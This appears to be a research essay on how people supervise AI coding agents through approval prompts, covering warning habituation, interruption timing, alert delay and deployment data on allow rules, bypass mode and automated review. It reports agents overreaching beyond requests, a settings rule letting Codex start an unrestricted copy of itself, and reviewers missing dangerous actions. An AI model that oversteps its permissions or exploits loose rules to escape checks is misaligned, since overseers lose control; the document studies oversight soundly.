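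Automated review cut the number of prompts by 44% but the average time people spent on prompts by only 16%. Each remaining prompt took about 12 seconds instead of eight, probably because the prompts that automated review removed were easy, such as requests to search the inbox for a booking. The simple handling-time model would overstate the saving here because it gives every prompt the same duration. The rule-writers spent about 31 seconds on their rules, which used up much of the time they saved on prompts. Because they wrote the rules only once, that time would matter less over a longer period.

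Overreach in this experiment is much milder than a dangerous shell command, and approving it isn't always a mistake. A person might be glad of $12 travel insurance they hadn't thought to ask for. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32% among people asked to approve each action and 61% among the rule-writers, so the gap between the groups remains.

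Assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. In the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gap between them and people who approved every action was 25 points. The bigger limitation for coding agents is that nobody in the study was a developer and no real money or data was at risk.

Even so, participants asked to approve each action refused 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Several differences could explain the gap. In Yan's study, each prompt described the action in plain language, bad requests were common, and participants were told that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. A developer usually has other work to do, and the effects of a command may not be obvious from its text.

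### Warnings that look the same every time

Neither study separates the effect of repetition from everything else that happens during a session. Research on older security warnings does this better. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity while people looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing of a warning and declined further after that. People habituated much less to *polymorphic* warnings, which change their appearance each time. A second experiment, which tracked mouse movements, had similar results.

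Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Fifteen people spent about half an hour in a scanner on each of five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 warnings, four times each. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, for instance with an added symbol, a red background or a jiggling motion. The researchers mixed in screenshots of ordinary software, some new each day. Tiredness should weaken the response to new images as well as old ones, so comparing the two let the researchers distinguish tiredness from habituation.

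The average number of points where people's eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day. People habituated more slowly to the warnings that varied.

People who look less at a warning may still respond correctly because they recognise it at a glance, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. Every weekday, students had to choose, install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Everyone passed a quiz on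 these four permissions before starting, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about 71 warnings each, or fewer than five per weekday. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among the 47 whose warnings changed in appearance.

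The permissions listed varied from app to app in both groups, so new text in a familiar layout wasn't enough to keep people's attention. Approval prompts for coding agents have the same weakness, because only the command changes from one prompt to the next.

The decline also happened with far fewer prompts per day than a busy coding agent produces. A developer who answers 40 prompts a day would pass 71 on the second day. At eight a day, they would pass it on the ninth working day. If the decline depends mainly on how many prompts a person has seen, a better permission policy slows it but doesn't stop it. Breaks might help. Students were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings, although that effect only just passed a one-sided significance test.

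Nothing bad ever happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may also have become less careful because they concluded that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect and argue that it can't explain the whole decline, because the students with changing warnings had the same harmless experience and stayed much more careful. By that reasoning, habituation accounts for at least 21 of the 32 percentage points lost with unchanging warnings, and learning that the warnings were empty could account for some or all of the other 11. Users of coding agents also learn that warnings are empty each time they approve a harmless command, and changing the prompt's appearance would do little to counter that.

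Vance and colleagues also review two earlier experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that resemble Anthropic's design. In the first, from 2013, online workers answered the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. This is close to the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers. In the second, a year later, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third of its earlier level, similar to the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed enough that the close match in numbers is partly luck, but researchers with no commercial interest in coding agents had found the same pattern more than a decade earlier.

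### Delay, which nobody varied

The participants in Yan's study and in the experiments by Vance and colleagues were already looking at the screen when a request appeared, which is roughly the position a perfect alert would put a user in. Many of them still approved things they should have refused, so late noticing can't be the main reason for careless approval in these experiments. Anthropic's testers may have looked away now and then, but the company reports no waiting times and didn't compare faster alerts with slower ones.

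Faster alerts could make habituation worse. Claude Code waits six seconds before sending an alert, so people who answer sooner never get one. The 40 prompts a day in the earlier example might produce only about 10 alerts, whereas immediate alerts would produce 40. The BYU Neurosecurity Lab warns in its slides that frequent notifications probably contribute to habituation to rare security messages, and recommends making security messages look distinct. By that reasoning, an alert for every routine command could teach users to ignore the one that matters, though nobody has tested this with coding agents.

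A delay might also affect attention independently of the alert. Someone who has been away from the prompts for an hour may read the next one more carefully, since responses to warnings recover after a rest. But if they return to six halted agents, they may rush through all six prompts to get the agents working again.

The experiments provide even less evidence about why people switch checks off, because the researchers measured how participants answered requests and didn't offer them a bypass mode. The closest option was the "go ahead" rule in Yan's study, which accounted for only 10 of 140 rules. Participants wrote those rules before they saw any prompts in the task. If developers also start out wanting the agent to ask, something about using it changes their minds, possibly the number of prompts or the time lost when they don't notice one.

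To separate these, researchers could randomly assign developers to faster or slower alerts and to more or fewer prompts, then follow them for several weeks of ordinary work with bypass mode available. If they planted one dangerous command per person, as Anthropic did, they would need about 840 developers in each group to reliably detect a rise from 13.6% to 18.6% in the share who caught it. Recording who turns on bypass mode would answer the question about switching checks off more directly, and it wouldn't require planting any dangerous commands.

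## Experiments on when an interruption should arrive

A faster alert gets a halted agent working again sooner, but it also interrupts whatever the developer has turned to in the meantime. Researchers were measuring this kind of disruption long before coding agents existed. *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety* (Bailey, Konstan and Carlis, 2001) starts from a very similar situation, in which an automated program needs a person's input and immediately interrupts them for it.

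### The cost to the interrupted work

Bailey and Konstan (2006) describe the experiment more fully in *On the need for attention-aware systems*. Fifty people did computer tasks that took about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. From time to time, they also got a second task that took about 20 seconds, such as choosing a headline for a news item or deciding whether to trade a stock. Half the participants got the second task in the middle of a main task and had to deal with it immediately. The other half got it between main tasks, so only the timing differed.

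People interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer to finish it, depending on the kind of task. They made twice as many errors, reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and their anxiety rose twice as much. On a 30-second task, the extra time is about one to eight seconds. In the earlier waiting-time example, the user was better off without an alert only if it added more than 274 seconds to each missed prompt, so these delays are far too small to matter there. The errors and annoyance are more worrying, because an annoyed developer may look for a way to stop the interruptions.

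Bailey and Konstan conclude that software should hold a message until the person finishes a task, when their mental workload briefly drops. They say a delay of a few seconds can be enough. That was true of 30-second tasks, but a developer tracking down a bug may not reach a natural break for an hour.

The best evidence for ordinary office work comes from a field study, *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007), which logged 2,267 hours of computer activity by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. Email alerts arrived about four times an hour and instant-message alerts about three. The researchers counted a switch to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert as an immediate response.

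| Measure | Email alerts | Instant-message alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate responses | 41% | 71% |
| Average time away before reopening any of the earlier windows | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time to resume the original work, after an immediate response | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |
| Further time to resume the original work, after a delayed response | 15 min 50 s | 12 min 2 s |

These averages are all well over 274 seconds. If an agent's alert drew people away for as long, and they got nothing done in that time, the alerts in the waiting-time example would do more harm than good.

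That reading is too pessimistic for several reasons. People spent much of the time on other work, including answering the message. Some very long absences raise the averages, and 27% of the windows people had just been using stayed untouched for more than two hours. The 2007 study also had no comparison period without alerts, and everyone the researchers interviewed said they checked their email without prompting. Approving a command takes seconds, while an email often brings a new task. Still, the field study shows a risk that a lab experiment with fixed tasks can't. People who responded to an alert went on to visit other programs before returning, and they seemed largely unaware of how long they had been gone.

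Timing made less difference here than in the lab. People who chose their own moment to respond took about as long to resume their work as people who responded at once. Perhaps choosing a good moment saves only seconds, which would be hard to detect when people are away from their work for half an hour.

On average, people took about five minutes to switch to their email after an alert. If developers treated alerts from agents the same way, Claude Code's six-second delay would add only about 2% to the wait. Some of the five minutes was deliberate waiting, which a faster alert can't remove. The models of waiting time count how long people take to become aware of a prompt, but someone who is aware of one may still want to finish a paragraph before responding. People answered instant messages sooner partly because they felt that somebody was waiting for them, and they may not feel that pressure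 with an agent.

### Memory for an unfinished task

Altmann and Trafton (2002) propose that people forget goals just as they forget other memories, which would explain why it takes effort to resume a task. In their theory, how easily a person recalls a goal depends on how much time they had to fix it in mind and whether something in view reminds them of it. They tested the theory with a computer simulation of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs and have to remember earlier goals. The simulation matched human data, but it did not test the theory's predictions about interruptions such as a ringing telephone.

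Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) use the term *interruption lag* for the time between an alert and the interruption, such as the time a phone rings before someone answers it. They proposed that people use this time to prepare to resume their task. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed a puzzle faster when they had a chance to prepare, and that changing the visual cues during the interruption made it harder to resume. In *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, Morgan, Patrick and Tiley compared a five-second lag with no lag in a copying task. The lag helped people who relied more on memory because looking up what they were copying took effort.

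Claude Code's six-second delay is about the same length, but it isn't an interruption lag because it runs before the alert, when the user doesn't know that anything is coming and can't prepare. Developers have time to prepare because they can leave the prompt waiting after they hear about it. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people who put off responding to an email alert finished paragraphs at about one and a half times their usual rate before they switched, apparently to leave their work in a tidy state. Those who switched within 15 seconds finished paragraphs at more than ten times the usual rate before switching. Users couldn't do this if a dialog took over the keyboard as soon as it appeared.

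*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. The puzzle experiments in *Interruption of the tower of London task* had the same result. A developer who studies a forty-line script before approving it therefore probably loses time both in reading it and in getting back to their own work. Someone who approves it at a glance avoids most of both delays.

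The design of the alert could reduce how much it disrupts other work. In the Microsoft study, people returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to covered ones. A small notification that shows the command and accepts an answer might therefore disrupt less than a terminal that opens on top of a half-written document, though it has little room for a long command.

### Warnings in the middle of another task

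Most research on interruptions measures the damage to the interrupted task. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) instead measured how people treat the interrupting message. Some of the team also studied habituation to security warnings.

In the first experiment, 24 people learned which permissions to refuse a browser extension and had to pass a quiz before starting. They then lay in a brain scanner and answered 18 warnings in each of three conditions, with about seven seconds for each warning. In one condition, they memorised a seven-digit code, answered a warning while keeping the code in mind, and then picked the code out of a list. In another, the warning came after they had picked out the code. In the last, they saw only warnings.

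People went against their training on 22.9% of the warnings that arrived while they were holding the code in mind. The rate was 8.8% when the warning came after the memory task and 7.4% when there was no memory task. The last two rates didn't differ significantly, so having just finished another task did little harm. In the scans, a brain region involved in recalling facts was less active when warnings interrupted the memory task, and the people whose activity there dropped most tended to make the most additional mistakes.

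This result bears most directly on careless approval because participants had to make decisions and got some of them wrong. It suggests that an alert in the middle of demanding work could lead people to approve commands they would otherwise refuse. But the experiment forced participants to do both tasks at once and answer within seven seconds, whereas developers can take longer and can first finish what they were doing or write it down.

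The second experiment was larger and more natural. The researchers paid 856 people in the United States a dollar each to help build an archive of online videos. Participants watched a 30-second commercial, described it in at least 25 words on another site, waited while the site appeared to process the video, and copied a confirmation code to get paid. Each participant saw one message during the task, at one of nine moments that Google engineers had helped choose. The message looked exactly like a real one from Google's Chrome browser and offered to remove unwanted software.

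| When the message appeared | People who clicked neither button |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| When moving to the second site | 46% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74% |
| While typing the description | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

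After Jenkins and colleagues adjusted for how long each message stayed on screen, each of the five quieter moments did significantly better than each of the four busy ones. People who responded at quieter moments also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers take as a sign that these people were reading.

The difference between the video conditions is especially relevant to agents. The message stayed on the page until the person answered it or closed the page, so people who saw it during the commercial could have responded 20 seconds later, but most never did. When the message appeared at the end of the video, more than half responded. People apparently decided to ignore the early message and didn't reconsider. If alerts from agents work the same way, people may keep ignoring one that arrives at a bad moment, and the agent may wait longer than if it had sent the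 alert later.

The second experiment is weaker evidence about the safety of approvals than the first, though, because clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response and the researchers didn't judge whether it was the right one. Ignoring an approval prompt also usually does no harm beyond the delay, because the agent waits. The danger comes later, if the user gets tired of finding halted agents and turns the prompts off.

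### Choosing when an agent should check in

Designers can also choose when the agent stops, instead of when the alert arrives. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put checks in a long task so that the user finishes it correctly in the least time. At these checks the user judges whether the work is right so far, rather than deciding whether the agent may take a particular action, as with an approval prompt.

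In an initial observation of eight people supervising commercial agents, seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When something had gone wrong, participants usually compared the result with what they wanted, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

The model puts a time on each part of this sequence. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

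T(i, j) = time to check + P(no error) × B(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo steps m to j + B(m − 1)]

B(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k* if all later checks are in the best places. The chance that the first error comes at step *m* is the chance that every earlier step since the last check went right, multiplied by the chance that step *m* goes wrong. For example, if each step has an 87.5% chance of success, the first error falls on the third step 9.6% of the time. The program starts from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check from each step.

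An online shopping task had eight steps of 20 seconds each. If the agent goes wrong at the first step and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user also checks after step three, the agent has to redo only 60 seconds of work. But the user then has to make an extra check every time, even when nothing has gone wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when the mistake came midway, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

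Afterwards, 39 participants preferred the checks along the way, seven preferred one at the end and two had no preference. More than three quarters disagreed that the extra checks had disrupted their flow. People evidently don't object to every extra request. These requests were useful because the agents made a mistake in every pair of runs the researchers compared. The success rates in the model imply that about a third of runs would have no mistake, and in those runs extra checks only take up time. The measured saving is therefore probably larger than users would get from agents with those success rates.

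This fits the policy explanation, in which the problem is requests about harmless things. A developer who answers a thousand prompts to catch one dangerous command is in a very different position from someone whose agent has just put the wrong item in the basket. In the model, too, checks become less worthwhile as the agent gets more reliable. A model that counts only time would eventually remove nearly all of them, even before irreversible actions. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

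The model also assumes that the user responds to each check immediately, and participants in the experiment had no competing work. If a user took five minutes to notice a check in the middle of the shopping task, the wait would be nearly twice as long as redoing the entire task. It therefore makes sense to check less often when users are slow to notice, while a reliable alert makes more frequent checks practical. This partly supports the latency explanation, even when the policy decides how often the agent stops.

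### Immediate, delayed and held alerts

An immediate alert seems to help the agent, which waits less, while holding the alert until a break helps the user. The experiment with the Chrome message suggests that the same timing can sometimes help both.

In the waiting-time example, a user notices a missed prompt after 300 seconds without an alert, or 20 seconds after an alert goes out. Suppose the user ignores 79% of alerts that arrive during an activity and 44% of those that arrive at a break, as people did with the message during and after the video. If they ignore the alert, they still find the prompt after 300 seconds. The agent then waits an average of 241 seconds if the alert goes out immediately, during an activity, and 177 seconds if the system holds it for a minute until a break. Holding the alert shortens the average wait as long as the break comes within about three minutes.

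But if the user ignores only 10% of immediate alerts, the average wait falls to 48 seconds. A held alert would then have to go out within 28 seconds to do better, even if nobody ignored it. So the choice between immediate and held alerts depends largely on how often developers ignore alerts from their agents, which these experiments didn't measure. Developers probably ignore fewer alerts than the participants who saw the Chrome message did, because developers want the agent to finish and the participants had no particular interest in cleaning up a browser.

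The choice also depends on how soon a break comes. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people spent less than a minute in one program, on average, before switching to another. The wait for a switch can be longer than this average suggests, because long stretches of work take up more of the day and an alert is more likely to arrive during one. A switch also isn't always a break, since a developer who moves from the code to its documentation may be in the middle of a difficult thought. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, tried to find better moments by modelling the structure of a task, which is easier when researchers have designed the task than when a developer is improvising. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, a news item about the Chrome study, software makers weren't timing their security warnings in this way.

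Claude Code uses a simpler six-second delay, apparently to avoid alerting people who are already at the terminal. In the waiting-time example, the delay prevents as many as 30 needless alerts a day and adds 60 seconds to the agent's idle time, or two seconds for each alert avoided. The extra wait seems worthwhile if people who get needless alerts learn to ignore the useful ones, a concern that also arises with delayed alarms in hospitals.

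The delay works less well for careful readers. A person who spends ten seconds reading a long command without touching the keyboard still gets the alert, while someone who approves it unread does not. The delay is also fixed, so the alert can still come at a bad moment for people who are busy elsewhere. A developer writing an email in another window is interrupted mid-sentence, just six seconds later than without the delay.

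### Whether faster alerts keep approval prompts on

None of these experiments tested whether the delay before an alert affects how many people switch off approval prompts. Jenkins and colleagues varied the timing, but each participant in the natural setting saw only one message and had no options to change. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of checks and asked which arrangement people preferred. In its review of work on the timing and granularity of permission decisions, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes only two experiments, Zhou's and one by Yan in which users approved actions or wrote rules for an assistant.

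The closest comparison is a two-week study of email notifications. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) recorded people's work and examined how having or not having notifications affected how they kept track of new messages. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants said they left alerts on despite the disruption because they wanted to know what had arrived. But the earlier study excluded anyone who had already turned alerts off, so it missed the people who minded them most.

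Email also differs from approval prompts in that turning off an email alert doesn't stop the email. A developer who finds an agent's alerts annoying can mute them and keep the prompts, or use bypass mode and get rid of both. Muting the alerts brings back the long unnoticed waits, which might lead the developer to use bypass mode a few weeks later. A trial of faster alerts would need to record both settings over time, because a count of bypass mode after the first week could miss people who had only muted their alerts so far.

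## Usage data from deployed coding agents

Companies that make coding agents keep long-term records of approval prompts and settings. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, and those people are doing their own work with their own files at stake. But the logs record what users clicked, not why, and the companies choose which figures to publish.

### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In May, it attributed this figure to its telemetry (usage records that the software sends back), and in August it put the rate at 97%. The March and August posts don't say which users or weeks the rates cover.

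The refusal rate appears to have fallen from 7% to 3% in five months. Users may have become less careful, but the agents may also have improved, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed. Auto mode took over reviewing for some users in March, so the people still answering prompts in August may differ from those who answered them before. Allow rules should have raised the refusal rate, because people mostly write them for commands they always approve, which leaves the more doubtful commands to trigger prompts.

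A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that many users click by reflex, although Anthropic argues that it suggests this. A careful user and a careless one can both approve 97% of prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous commands. The careful user might refuse nine of those, plus 21 harmless ones because the agent was taking the wrong approach. The careless user might refuse 30 prompts at random, which gives only a 3% chance of stopping each dangerous command. A 97% approval rate would prove that dangerous commands got through only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous.

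Data from OpenAI suggest that the share may be lower. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's own staff use Codex. In manual mode, Codex works freely inside a sandbox and asks before doing anything outside it. In what the paper calls an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer considered all 720 instead. It refused seven and approved 713, or 99%, which is a higher approval rate than that of Claude Code's users.

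The comparison is loose because the two products require approval for different things, and the automated reviewer checks for serious harm, while a person may refuse a command because it wastes time. The reviewer also missed about 10% of the dangerous actions in one of OpenAI's synthetic tests. OpenAI measured the reviewer's usual approval rate, 99.1%, on requests that users had approved, so it doesn't show how often those users refused.

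Still, the snapshot gives rare numerical support to one premise of the policy explanation, that agents mostly ask permission for harmless actions. If the reviewer was right, about 99% of the interruptions would have been for safe actions. The snapshot does not show that people approve requests without reading them. The evidence for that comes mainly from experiments, such as the one in which 1,053 testers each saw a planted dangerous command.

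### Plans and commands

Claude Code can also present a plan and wait for the user to approve it. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. Both kinds of request halt the agent, and the user can be late in noticing either. If delay were what made people careless, rejection rates should be similar for plans and permission requests that had waited equally long.

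Delay could still contribute to the difference. Someone who has just asked for a plan may be waiting for it, while someone who returns to find an agent stuck on a command may approve it in a hurry. Anthropic doesn't report how long either kind of request went unanswered. But if commands were wrong as often as plans are, a hurried user who cared about the content would presumably refuse more than 3% of them, so most of the difference probably comes from what the agent is asking.

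A user who read everything with equal care would still reject more plans than commands, so the gap does not mean that users read plans 13 times more attentively. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and a plan for a vaguely worded task gives the user far more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

Independent data also show that people who use coding agents aren't generally passive. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions voluntarily logged by developers who work on public code. A *turn* is one instruction from the user and the work the agent does in response. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, for instance by correcting the result or reporting that it didn't work. The rate of pushback was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote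 virtually all the code.

A language model did the classifying, and developers who volunteer to publish their sessions may be unusually engaged. The collection also includes Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but these figures cover only Claude Code. Allowing for these limits, the pattern fits the one for plans: people often object when judging a proposal or a finished result, but seldom when judging a single step. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar split in a survey, where many developers who reviewed code carefully still approved actions without looking closely.

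This evidence covers how people answer requests but doesn't explain why they switch them off, since someone who approves every command may be content to keep doing so.

### What people allow in advance

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a handwritten allow rule for shell commands in their settings files. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a broad rule for an interpreter, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

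If a rule allows every command beginning with `python`, the agent can write a new script and run it immediately, even if the user would have to approve a shell command that did the same thing. Anthropic therefore considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything, and auto mode ignores it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI had the same rule. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its restrictions turned off.

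Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% of users let the agent run almost any shell command without approval, and hardly anyone has written only narrow rules. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about 24% of all users give the agent that much freedom.

A count by an outside security company makes the lower figure more plausible. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories and published the results in January.

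| Command allowed with any arguments | Share of files | What the agent can do unasked |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and run another program on whatever it finds |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send code to a shared repository |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python code |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript code |
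| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

Some files contain several of these rules, so the share that allows at least one of Python, Node and `bash` is somewhere between 14.5% and 31.5%. The comparable share in Anthropic's figures is 48% if they refer only to rule-writers. If they refer to all users, the share is about 97% of rule-writers, which is much harder to reconcile with UpGuard's count.

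Neither reading matches exactly, and there are good reasons not to expect it to. UpGuard counted project files rather than developers, so someone with ten projects who allowed Python in only one would add one permissive file and nine without that rule. Its data are also about five months older. Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, so those who publish them may be less cautious than most. UpGuard sells security services and calls the share of files that allow `rm` shocking, but its counts are simple.

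The table also shows that a rule can easily allow more than it appears to. A developer who allows `find` probably wants the agent to search for files without asking, and may not know that the command can start other programs. According to UpGuard, Claude Code suggests rules after a user repeatedly approves similar actions, and a suggested rule may cover a command with any arguments. Some users who appear to have switched off a check may therefore have accepted a suggestion without realising how much it covered.

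These rules mostly concern commands that agents run all the time. The most common rule in UpGuard's list, found in 32.6% of files, allows `git add`, which marks changes for saving. This pattern fits the policy explanation, since users seem to be removing the prompts they consider pointless. It fits the latency explanation nearly as well, because the commands that trigger the most prompts also lead to the most missed prompts. The policy explanation has slightly more support because users chose to allow particular commands. A user who minded only the waiting would object to all prompts equally and could remove them all at once with bypass mode.

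Rules also stay in place after they are no longer needed. According to the documentation for Apache Magpie, an open-source software framework, broad interpreter rules pile up because each is easy to add for a short-lived purpose. A count of settings files may therefore overstate how many people would choose the same rules today. UpGuard found that only 1.1% of settings files contained any rule forbidding an action.

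### Sessions that start in bypass mode

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" is a much narrower choice, since according to Anthropic's documentation it is permanent but applies only to that command in that project folder. The 62% includes both developers who once allowed a project's tests to run and developers who haven't seen a prompt for months. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of users who had ever tried bypass mode, and weak evidence of how many rely on it.

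Users start 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode. People who start many sessions a day count for more in this figure, so the share of users who choose bypass mode could be well below a quarter. Some of these sessions presumably run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable.

Users set the mode before a session begins, so a missed prompt in that session can't have caused the choice, but one in an earlier session could have. A developer who came back from lunch to find that the agent had stopped after two minutes may have started every session since in bypass mode. A developer who was tired of approving `git add` may have done the same. The number is therefore consistent with both notification delay and approval fatigue.

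Bypass mode limits what faster alerts could achieve, because sessions in that mode trigger almost no prompts. Its users would notice an improvement only if they switched back to a mode with approval prompts. To do that, they would need to hear about the improvement and believe it was real.

Anthropic could use its logs to test the latency explanation more directly than the published figures do. Some terminals display Claude Code's alerts without setup, while others display nothing. If people switch to bypass mode because they notice prompts late, bypass mode should be more common among users of terminals that display no alerts. These users may differ in other ways, so a comparison over time would be better. Version 2.1.233 added a permission alert to the desktop app and the VS Code extension, while the terminal version already had one. A fall in the use of bypass mode among desktop and VS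 Code users after that release, with no similar fall among terminal users, would be good evidence for the latency explanation.

Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and that 90% of turns took less than a minute and a half. These figures limit how common long waits could be only if they include time spent waiting for the user to answer a prompt. In that case, fewer than one turn in ten can have contained a five-minute wait. Even so, people are most likely to walk away during long turns, and a few bad waits in those turns might be enough to make someone switch off the prompts.

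### How supervision changes with experience

If something about using an agent makes people give up on prompts, bypass mode and similar settings should become more common with experience. The best available data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, meaning the user approved nothing by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

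More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That reading is reasonable, though the rise in interruptions can be described in different ways. The rate nearly doubled, but a rise of four percentage points can also be seen as small, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Part of the rise may also be mechanical, because a user who sees prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user without prompts can stop it only by interrupting.

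People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer the work. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed what they wanted (5%). Danger isn't among these common reasons. Interrupting is also a poor substitute for an approval prompt when an action is quick and permanent, because a command can delete a folder before anyone can stop it.

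The experience curve might not show people changing their behavior. The study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have started about five a day, including weekends. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. People who distrusted the agent or couldn't stand the prompts may have quit before reaching 750 sessions. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would avoid this problem.

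Anthropic points out that Claude Code's default at the time also required approval. Users who changed the setting could therefore only move towards more autonomy, and some would take a while to discover how. The use of automatic approval would rise over time even if many people had wanted it on their first day.

If the change is real, the policy explanation easily accounts for it: after hundreds of harmless prompts, users conclude that the prompts aren't worth answering. The latency explanation can also account for it, since experienced users may give the agent longer tasks and leave it alone more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic's explanation, that users gradually come to trust the agent, doesn't quite match either one. People who trust the agent may switch the prompts off even if the prompts never annoyed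 them, in which case neither quicker alerts nor fewer prompts would have stopped them.

Data from Anthropic's staff partly support the idea that people step in less because they trust the agent more. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop makes sense if the agent needed less correcting.

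Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This resembles the policy explanation, except that the problem is the number of prompts, whether or not they concern harmless actions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so most were probably harmless enough. Anthropic used a model to make these judgments from limited context, and found that the model tended to overestimate how often a person was involved.

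### Serious harm in flagged sessions

None of these figures measures whether people who answer prompts end up with less damage. Anthropic made one such comparison, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

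Harm with a severity score of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

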